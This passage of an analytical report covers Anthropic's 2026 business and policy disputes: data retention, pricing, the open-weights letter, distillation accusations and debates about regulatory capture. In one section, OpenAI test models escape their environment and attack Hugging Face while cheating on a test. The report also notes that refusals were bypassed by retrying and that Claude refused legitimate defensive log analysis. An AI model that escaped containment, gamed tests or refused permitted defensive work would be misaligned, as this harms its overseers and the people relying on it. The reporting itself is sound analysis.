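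The reversal was also incomplete. In November, 30-day storage was still the default for Anthropic's most capable models, including the new Fable 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*. While Anthropic phased in the new system, eligible customers could have zero retention for their own internal applications. A software company that sold a product built on Claude needed separate terms before it could offer zero retention to its customers, and Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement. The companies most worried about competing with Anthropic were therefore still negotiating with it over zero retention, which they had to promise their own customers.

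### Price, capacity and quality in the spring

Some developers were unhappy with Claude well before Fable. In April, *Anthropic's growing pains* (Axios, 2026) described two months of complaints. Some developers thought Opus 4.6 had got worse and accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading it. Its successor, Opus 4.7, did much better on benchmarks, but some users found it buggy, uneven and more expensive to run. Anthropic was short of computing power, so customers ran into tighter limits and occasional outages.

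Some users found that Claude Code was missing from the $20-a-month subscription. Anthropic said this was a test on a small share of users, but fears of a wider price increase persisted. The company was also pushing business customers toward paying by usage. A spokesperson attributed the strain to "extraordinary demand" and acknowledged that things had not always gone smoothly.

These shortages gave customers a practical reason to find a second supplier, although having more customers than it could comfortably serve meant Anthropic was nearly the opposite of isolated. In *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, Liu wrote that his startup's AI agents had become slow and inconsistent, which he blamed on delays, outages and a decline in Claude's output. His company rebuilt its software so that it could switch models at any time. He also reported that developers were angry that Anthropic had restricted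 Claude's use with some outside tools, such as OpenClaw. Liu is one founder writing an opinion piece, and he relied partly on anonymous conversations, but he had direct knowledge of his own company's decision to rebuild.

The accusation about Opus 4.6 is harder to assess, because a model can seem worse when its maker has changed it, when the service is overloaded or when users start giving it harder work. Axios reported the accusation as a suspicion. The hidden limits in Fable do not prove it, but they made such suspicions harder for Anthropic to dismiss.

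In September, Anthropic responded to the complaints about price by releasing Fable 5.1. The company kept the main rates the same but charged 75% less for cache reads, in which a model reuses material it has already processed, such as files that a programming agent consults hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimated that typical work would cost about 25% less than with Fable 5, and some long agent tasks up to 45% less.

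### What it costs to be able to switch

Suppose a software company has annual revenue of $20 million and spends 15% of it, or $3 million, on Claude. Its managers consider rebuilding the product to run on several models, which would cost $600,000 once, plus $200,000 a year to test each new model and keep the connections working.

The managers expect that the company could save $540,000 a year by moving 30% of its work to a model that costs 60% less. Being able to switch models would also reduce the cost of a serious disruption, such as a long outage or an unacceptable new contract term. They put the chance of one at 10% a year, and think it would cost $2 million if Claude were the only option and $500,000 if they could switch. The expected saving is 10% of the $1.5 million difference, or $150,000 a year.

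A company of the same size that spends only 2% of revenue on Claude has less to gain. Under the table's assumptions, its savings shrink in proportion to its spending, but its upkeep cost is the same.

| Per year | Spends 15% of revenue on Claude | Spends 2% of revenue on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on Claude before the change | $3,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Saving from the cheaper model | $540,000 | $72,000 |
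| Expected saving in a disruption | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Upkeep | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Net gain or loss | $490,000 | −$108,000 |

The first company recovers its $600,000 in about 15 months. The second would lose money every year and should probably stay with one supplier, whatever it thinks of Anthropic.

Most of the first company's gain comes from the lower price. Without it, protection against disruption would be worth $150,000 a year, less than the upkeep. For that protection alone to cover the upkeep, the chance of a disruption would have to exceed about 13% a year. To also recover the building cost within three years, it would have to exceed about 27%. Those odds would have looked reasonable after a spring of outages, new storage terms and the 18-day shutdown that the Commerce Department caused in June, though they may have looked high in 2025.

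The first company would still send 70% of its work to Claude and pay Anthropic $2.1 million a year, whether it made the change out of distrust or only to save money.

Even if Figma replaced Claude inside its own product, Claude Design would still compete for its users.

### Which complaints apply to other suppliers

AI labs commonly compete with their customers. OpenAI sells Codex, a programming tool that competes with its own customers' products. Google released a new version of its design tool, Stitch, on March 20, four weeks before Claude Design, according to Konigi's *Claude Design has the incumbents scrambling*. Figma would have faced competition from a frontier lab even without Claude Design. The Decoder compared the labs with Microsoft and Google, which in earlier decades used their dominant platforms to favor their own applications. Anthropic was growing extremely fast in 2026, but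 it did not have that kind of control over its customers, as the efforts to switch show.

Field alleges that Anthropic recruited partners for a product and then turned it into a competitor to them. This charge is more particular to Anthropic, since many suppliers enter their customers' markets. The public evidence comes mainly from the partners' side, and a single episode does not establish a pattern.

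The hidden limits in Fable were Anthropic's own choice and the most clearly blameworthy of these decisions, as the company effectively admitted. Understanding AI judged Fable's visible filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the June reversal. At first, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic said in September that its biology filters interrupted harmless elementary and medical questions 85% less often than at Fable's launch.

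Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule set it apart from competitors for about twelve weeks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule a "big unforced error", especially because OpenAI and others had kept zero retention. OpenAI faced the same conflict between privacy and monitoring as its models grew more dangerous. In August it announced Private Safety Processing, a way to check for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs, and Anthropic followed with its own system a few weeks later. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* noted that Anthropic's customers still had to store data for its software to monitor, though they now controlled where and how long they stored it.

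## Public letters and statements on open-weight models

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a strong alternative for software companies that wanted to depend less on Claude, and promised to publish the model's weights by July 27. Some officials in Washington wanted to restrict Chinese models, and within weeks more than 200 organizations had signed a public letter defending open weights. Anthropic's decision not to sign became a standard example of its isolation, although Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter.

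### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

Moonshot's K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot claimed less than that headline, saying K3 still trailed both models overall, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Even if the gap was six months, K3 was attractive to American companies because it cost much less.

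Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived old plans to restrict such models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have effectively cut off American users without a license. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had since left the government.

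David Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Axios did not name the labs.

Senior officials soon focused their public complaints on copying. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions. Both also praised open development. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), they treated small-scale or authorized distillation as normal and covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft.

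### How the list of signatories grew

Twenty-five organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on July 24. They compared open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. They asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They did not mention China or Kimi K3.

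Microsoft had shepherded the letter, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted it in his first post on X. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted that, awkwardly, Xi Jinping had told a conference in Shanghai a week earlier that China stood for openness in AI. Huang was therefore using the same argument for American leadership that Beijing was using for its own.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter on its first day. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described a split between the closed labs and everyone else, which lasted only a weekend. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed but Google had not. Google and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had signed by Monday, July 27. Amazon had signed by July 28, according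 to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

PPC Land counted 77 names in its article on Amodei's reply, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 235 on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*. A later edition, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 names. They include Notion and Box, software companies whose executives had criticized Anthropic's treatment of customers or predicted that Anthropic would have to back down.

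The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarized a New York Times account of the lobbying. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security to push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the two companies would succeed and organized a response through private messages and calls. If the account is right, Google probably supported the letter from the start. The Next Web, however, had assumed that Google stayed away at first for the same reason as Anthropic and then changed its mind.

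### Where Amodei agreed with the signatories

Amodei replied on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website. He had little quarrel with the economic half of the letter.

| Subject | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task | Agrees, and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good |
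| Competition | Open weights create rivalry among developers of models, chips, cloud services and applications | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Customer control | Customers can keep their own data, adapt a model and avoid dependence on one provider | Agrees |
| Distillation | It is a normal technique, and targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees on targeted measures, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
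| Safeguards | More people can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop protections | Doubts that openness necessarily makes this easier |
| Attack and defense | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more |

Amodei thought it pointless to stop American companies from using Chinese models, partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

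Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban does not directly contradict the Times, which reported a push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. He openly supports tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation, which would restrict Moonshot without banning a category of model. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, so it is still unclear whether its lobbyists asked for more than he did.

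The word "necessarily" also made his disagreement look larger. The signatories had written only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Huang wrote more bluntly on X that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

### Amodei's three proposals

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it makes no difference whether such a model has open weights, because China could train the most dangerous one in secret and give it only to its army and security services. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their makers did not intend. He made three proposals.

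- Chip controls: the US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American labs without them.
- Action on industrial-scale distillation: copying needs far less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls.
- Mandatory safety testing: every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei praised industry proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

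Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described these as chokepoints that determine how powerful open models can become. The signatories had not mentioned chip exports. The main conflict between the two sides might be over testing. If a model can help make a biological weapon and its safeguards are easy to remove, a strict regulator would presumably forbid publishing the weights. That would restrict an open model even without a ban on the whole category.

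The release of K3 also exposed a weakness in the testing proposal, since American and British testers had no power to stop a company in Beijing. The two governments' testing bodies published an assessment of K3 on July 23. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot released the 1.56-terabyte weights on July 27 as planned. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China has no interest in AI-made biological weapons either.

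In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considered chip controls the easiest of the three proposals to enforce, because chips are scarce and traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. The firm also approved of basing testing on a model's abilities and exempting small developers, but it did not think AI labs alone should set the thresholds.

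By August, the US government had moved closer to Amodei's position on some points and further from it on others. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips. But the White House chose voluntary pre-release testing for closed models. Its framework ruled out using that testing arrangement to restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and officials had still not decided what to do about Chinese ones.

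### Whether openness makes safeguards easier

People who study safeguards benefit from open weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to a model's weights. Amodei made a related point when he mentioned research by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio, into training methods that might make open models safer.

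Safeguards are much harder to keep in place once a model's weights are released. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, filter requests and ban users, but it cannot do any of this reliably when people run the model on their own computers. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. This training stays in the weights, but AISI found that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

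The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. It also found that the model may be better than other Chinese open models at resisting prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, though people who host it themselves can get around those safeguards.

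Openness does not explain every weak safeguard. The two institutes first tested K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and even then its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot could presumably have made the hosted version stricter. Closed models also have failures, such as the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable in June. But Anthropic could respond to that bypass by training a new filter and applying it to every user, whereas Moonshot cannot change the copies of K3 that other people have downloaded.

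Kevin Bryan defended Anthropic in the Journal on the grounds that released weights cannot be recalled. AISI made the same point and called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Amodei has the stronger argument on safeguards once a model is dangerous enough to need them. Because weights cannot be recalled, attackers would keep their copies of a model even if American businesses were forbidden to use it, which also supports his objection to a ban.

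### Whether broad access helps defenders

The signatories could point to an attack on Hugging Face that same month. An autonomous AI system broke into the company's servers, stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Reconstructing the attack meant analyzing more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face first tried leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also meant that the analysis did not send the stolen credentials or the attacker's data outside the company.

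A Chinese open model did a defensive job that Anthropic's safeguards prevented Claude from doing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's closed models, Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". The episode is embarrassing for a company that doubts open models help defenders more than attackers.

But the attackers were closed models too. OpenAI had reduced some of its models' usual refusals to test their hacking abilities. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. The episode supports the signatories' claim that closed models can fail in dangerous ways, but it does not show what happens when attackers get good open models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommended that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an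 attack.

Closed labs could solve part of the problem by giving trusted security teams versions of their models with fewer restrictions. Mishcon de Reya favored this kind of tiered access. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for it, and using a hosted model still means sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside supplier.

Research on the other side of the question concerns how soon attackers could get today's best hacking abilities without safeguards. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use the gap to find and fix flaws, so they have less time when it shrinks.

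AISI and CAISI then tested K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

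K3 was therefore well behind the frontier as a hacking tool in July. The testers still considered it capable of attacking small, poorly defended company systems once it had access. The simulated network had no active defenders and a built-in attack route, so real networks could be harder to attack. The public could use K3 at full strength but not the American models, which were tested with their safeguards switched off.

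A long attack simulation cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price, a small hospital could check its network far more often, but a criminal could also attack far more networks.

Biology may be different from software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Amodei argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defenses would take years even in the best case. He used Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as his example. The argument is plausible, but AISI tested only cyber abilities and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

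The evidence does not establish that broad access favors attackers or defenders in general. Hugging Face showed that it can matter a great deal to a defender with good engineers and its own hardware. Which side benefits more probably also depends on how close open models are to the frontier and how fast people can repair the damage. Amodei's case for testing models before release is strongest where repair is slow.

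### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

Anthropic first made detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. It accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used resellers who spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

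| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and ways to avoid politically censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way and saw the company redirect almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

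A distiller's individual questions may look ordinary. Anthropic described, for example, prompts asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst that arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek allegedly gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which a lab can use to train its own model.

In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger operation. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a report carried by Euronext. That is more exchanges than in the three earlier campaigns combined.

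Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment methods and details of the requests. It said some of the request details in Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. That is some evidence for its claim, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records and had an interest in the conclusion. The evidence for Kratsios's accusation about K3 is weaker. He gave no details of how the government had reached its conclusion, and Moonshot denied the accusation.

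Moonshot had only about 18 days to copy Fable before launching K3, because Fable was available for just three days in June and 15 in July. That may have been enough to refine a nearly finished model, given how quickly MiniMax allegedly switched targets, but Fable is unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability. Moonshot could have learned much more from earlier Claude models. Mowshowitz's description of K3 as "somewhat distilled" seems about right.

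Anthropic had some support in this dispute. The White House took its side in the same week that Silicon Valley was criticizing the company for not signing the letter. In April, two House committee chairmen had opened an investigation that covered distillation by Chinese labs. Even the letter's signatories accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern.

### The book settlement and the charge of hypocrisy

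Critics had little sympathy for Anthropic's complaint. The company had trained Claude on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking, and had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Fortune (2026) had already asked in February where theft ended and standard industry practice began. Mishcon de Reya wrote that taking others' work without permission and then objecting when others do the same "requires more explanation than it has received".

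In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled the claims over the pirated copies, not the training, for $1.5 billion. By the same reasoning, training another model on Claude's answers, known as distillation, need not be wrong in itself. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects to fake accounts, evasion of its ban on Chinese customers and copying on a scale meant to reproduce its product.

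That reply is partly reasonable, but Anthropic also obtained its pirated library by improper means, which is roughly what it accuses the Chinese labs of doing. Unlike the labs, it has since paid for the material. The fair use ruling does little for writers who think a company should ask before training on their work. Most of them never had a protection like the one in Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

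The charge of hypocrisy does not weaken the national security argument, because if distillation helps the Chinese military obtain better AI, it does so regardless of how Anthropic treated authors. Mishcon de Reya suggested that the legal case would probably depend on contracts, because copyright and trade secret law do not fit distillation neatly. A lab that opens accounts under false names has arguably accepted Anthropic's terms and broken them, but someone who trains a model on Claude's answers found on the public web has probably not agreed to any terms.

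### Whether Anthropic made the same argument in June

The Next Web accused Anthropic of a different inconsistency. It said Anthropic had objected to the Commerce Department's June order on the same grounds as the letter, that restricting a capable model does not remove the capability and only takes it from people who obey the rules.

Anthropic was asking the government to judge a model by how much danger it added to what was already available. By that test, an open model well behind the frontier deserves fairly lenient treatment, and K3's defenders could cite its results on the hacking tests.

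The Next Web also gave the best answer, that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled and was not asking to give the weights away. This difference matters because a small chance of a serious mistake is easier to accept when someone can correct it. The June shutdown is good evidence of this. Anthropic turned Fable off worldwide within hours of receiving the order, but no government could have K3 shut off that way after July 27.

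Amodei's reply, published the same day critics were asking why Anthropic was silent, removes much of the remaining inconsistency. In arguing against a ban on Chinese models, he applied a position close to Anthropic's earlier one to its competitors' products. In June Anthropic thought a narrow weakness in its own model was too little reason to withdraw it, but Amodei did not explain how serious a weakness in an open model would have to be to prevent its release.

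### What a signature shows about a company

Companies could sign without releasing any weights. TechRadar found the text vague enough to interpret in several ways. A company could sign because it publishes open models, uses them, sells the chips that run them or dislikes government restrictions in general.

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) looked at what some of the signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run their own models. Replit, a programming platform, hoped Chinese models would bring prices down. OpenAI may have feared letting officials decide which models companies could offer, having just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but avoided directly opposing a ban on Chinese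 ones.

OpenAI is the clearest example of why the list of signatories is a poor guide to company policy. If the Times was right, OpenAI lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals, as Anthropic did, before it signed the letter against "premature restrictions". It told the Times that progress in Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework, which is close to what Amodei wanted. Someone who saw only the list would think the two companies had opposite policies.

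Companies that did not sign the August letter may also support open models. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, is not on the list of signatories, but Axios reported that it was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on July 27 to support open models. Amazon signed the letter while remaining one of Anthropic's largest investors, so partners could evidently disagree with Anthropic on this issue without ending the relationship.

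Anthropic's refusal to sign is more informative than most of the signatures because Amodei explained it. He mostly agreed with the letter and could have avoided several days of attacks by signing it, as OpenAI did. Instead, he publicly disputed two of its claims about safety. His refusal left Anthropic as the only leading American lab that did not sign, though not the only one with doubts about powerful open models.

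## Whether Anthropic's support for regulation serves its own interest

Dario Amodei wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable AI model, including open-weight models that compete with Claude. Several critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes rules for its own benefit, and think Amodei wants the tests partly because they would hurt those competitors. If the critics are right, Anthropic's unusual enthusiasm for regulation is partly a business strategy, and its competitors have good reason to resent it.

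### The accusation

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

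By August 2026 Sacks had expanded his argument, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Sacks argued that Anthropic uses fear to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which drives out startups and open-source developers. He compared a regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such delays.

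The venture capitalist Bill Gurley was speaking publicly about regulatory capture in AI as early as September 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). When OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for controls on Chinese competitors in 2025, he complained that AI companies were "begging for protection from competition" (quoted in Malik, 2025). In May 2026 he called Anthropic "one of the most aggressive lobbying startups of all time" (Benzinga, *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software*).

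But after spending about a month reading Anthropic's public material, Gurley also suspected that some people at the company were excited about building a species superior to humans. He said he did not know which theory frightened him more, according to *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026). The second theory is also critical of Anthropic, but it assumes that the company's leaders believe what they write about the power of AI, while the capture theory is most convincing if they don't.

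Vishal Misra, the Columbia vice dean who spoke to the Journal, argued that frightening the public gives Anthropic leverage to get the rules it wants. Doescher (2026) added a financial motive in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*. She argued that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers.

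A frightened public is not enough for this strategy to work. The resulting rules must also cost Anthropic's rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

### Three economic theories

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it, whereas people had usually explained regulation as protection for the public. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes or fix prices. Butter producers, for instance, would like the state to suppress margarine. The industry offers politicians votes and money, and usually wins because each of its few members has a lot at stake, while the cost to each consumer is too small to be worth a fight. Stigler's theory predicts that established AI companies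 will ask for rules that keep out new labs or weaken substitutes such as open-weight models, and will spend money to get them.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain from a rule that also costs it money. Suppose a new standard adds $1 per unit to a large firm's costs and $4 per unit to its smaller rivals' costs. The rivals raise their prices or produce less, and the market price goes up by $3. The large firm now makes $2 more on each unit it sells. In general, the firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. It can do so without driving anyone out of business or first losing money, as it would in a price war. Their theory predicts that Anthropic will accept burdens on itself only if they burden its competitors more, so its willingness to be regulated doesn't prove good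 faith.

Bruce Yandle, a former regulatory economist in Washington, supplied the best-known image in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers benefited because legal shops closed for the day. Yandle's theory predicts that lasting regulation will have both moral and commercial supporters. It also suggests looking closely at the details of a rule, because the commercial supporters may care about them more than the moral ones do.

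Anthropic is hard to classify in Yandle's theory because it could be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. The same people sincerely fear AI and own shares in a company that sells it.

### Who would pay for testing

Suppose the law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on testing, including staff, computing power and outside evaluators. A very large lab has $50 billion in annual revenue, a mid-sized lab has $1 billion, and a startup has $20 million. The two larger labs build highly capable models, while the startup builds a much weaker one.

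| Developer | Annual revenue | Testing cost with no exemption | Testing cost if less capable models are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large lab | $50 billion | 0.04% of revenue | 0.04% of revenue |
| Mid-sized lab | $1 billion | 2% of revenue | 2% of revenue |
| Startup | $20 million | 100% of revenue | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the rule would destroy the startup and barely affect the very large lab, as Sacks fears. The exemption Amodei endorses for less capable models would save the startup but would not help the mid-sized lab, which would still pay 50 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest lab. The exemption therefore addresses the concern that testing would wipe out small companies, but not the concern that it would favor the biggest labs over the next tier.

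The largest lab's advantage might still be small. A fixed cost doesn't change what a company pays to serve one more customer, so a rival that stays in the market has no immediate reason to raise prices. The largest lab would gain mainly if the mid-sized lab gave up on building its next model. A 2% cost might discourage a company that is already losing money, but it is small compared with the cost of training.

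The type of exemption also matters, and Anthropic has proposed two. In his July post, Amodei favored exempting models by capability. Anthropic's June *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would regulate a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A hypothetical fourth company that builds a highly capable open-weight model, with $100 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget, would owe nothing under the June proposal. Under a rule based only on capability, it would owe $20 million, or 20% of its revenue.

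The June version is therefore easier on small competitors, and arguably less safe, since their models can be dangerous too. Its threshold would be a strange choice if Anthropic wanted to use testing against open-weight startups. Sacks has nevertheless warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more than larger ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That could happen indirectly, because a startup that adapts someone else's open model would suffer if testing delayed or stopped the model's release, even though the startup itself was exempt. In *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, Bokhari (2026) thought that a crackdown on distillation could also restrict open models.

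In August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn. This is believable for rules that delay releases. If the best open models are four months behind, a one-month wait before each frontier release would cut the frontier labs' lead by about a quarter. But it would not change the order among those labs, because all of them would have to wait.

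Testing would also do little to help Anthropic compete with Google, which is far richer and could more easily afford it. Mishcon de Reya made the general point that a well-funded frontier lab can meet these obligations more easily than a small open-source team.

### State laws, donations and lobbying

Anthropic supported three state laws on frontier AI: SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could use the information to write more precise rules.

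These obligations add fairly little work for Anthropic, which already publishes most of this material, so it gave up little by supporting them. The laws could put competitors that disclose less at a slight disadvantage, but requiring companies to publish a document does little to keep new ones out of the market.

Amodei was less enthusiastic about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed. He had mixed feelings because he feared that a rigid list of requirements would waste effort. Anthropic's experience with its own scaling policy had led him to think that rules that matter very little could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work. His concern is some evidence that he was not trying to burden rivals, since a company with that aim would not mind the wasted work. It does not rule out a selfish dislike of regulation, which would lead a company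 to raise the same objection.

In February 2026, Anthropic also announced a gift to Public First Action, Brad Carson's political nonprofit. Fortune (2025), in an article it updated after publication, put the gift at $20 million. Amodei had insisted on giving in Anthropic's name, whereas Yandle's bootleggers prefer to stay out of sight.

Politico found that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying during part of 2025, according to Gizmodo. In June 2026 Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's new proposals on testing models and on job losses. This is a lot of money for a young company, and Stigler would expect an industry to spend money to get regulation.

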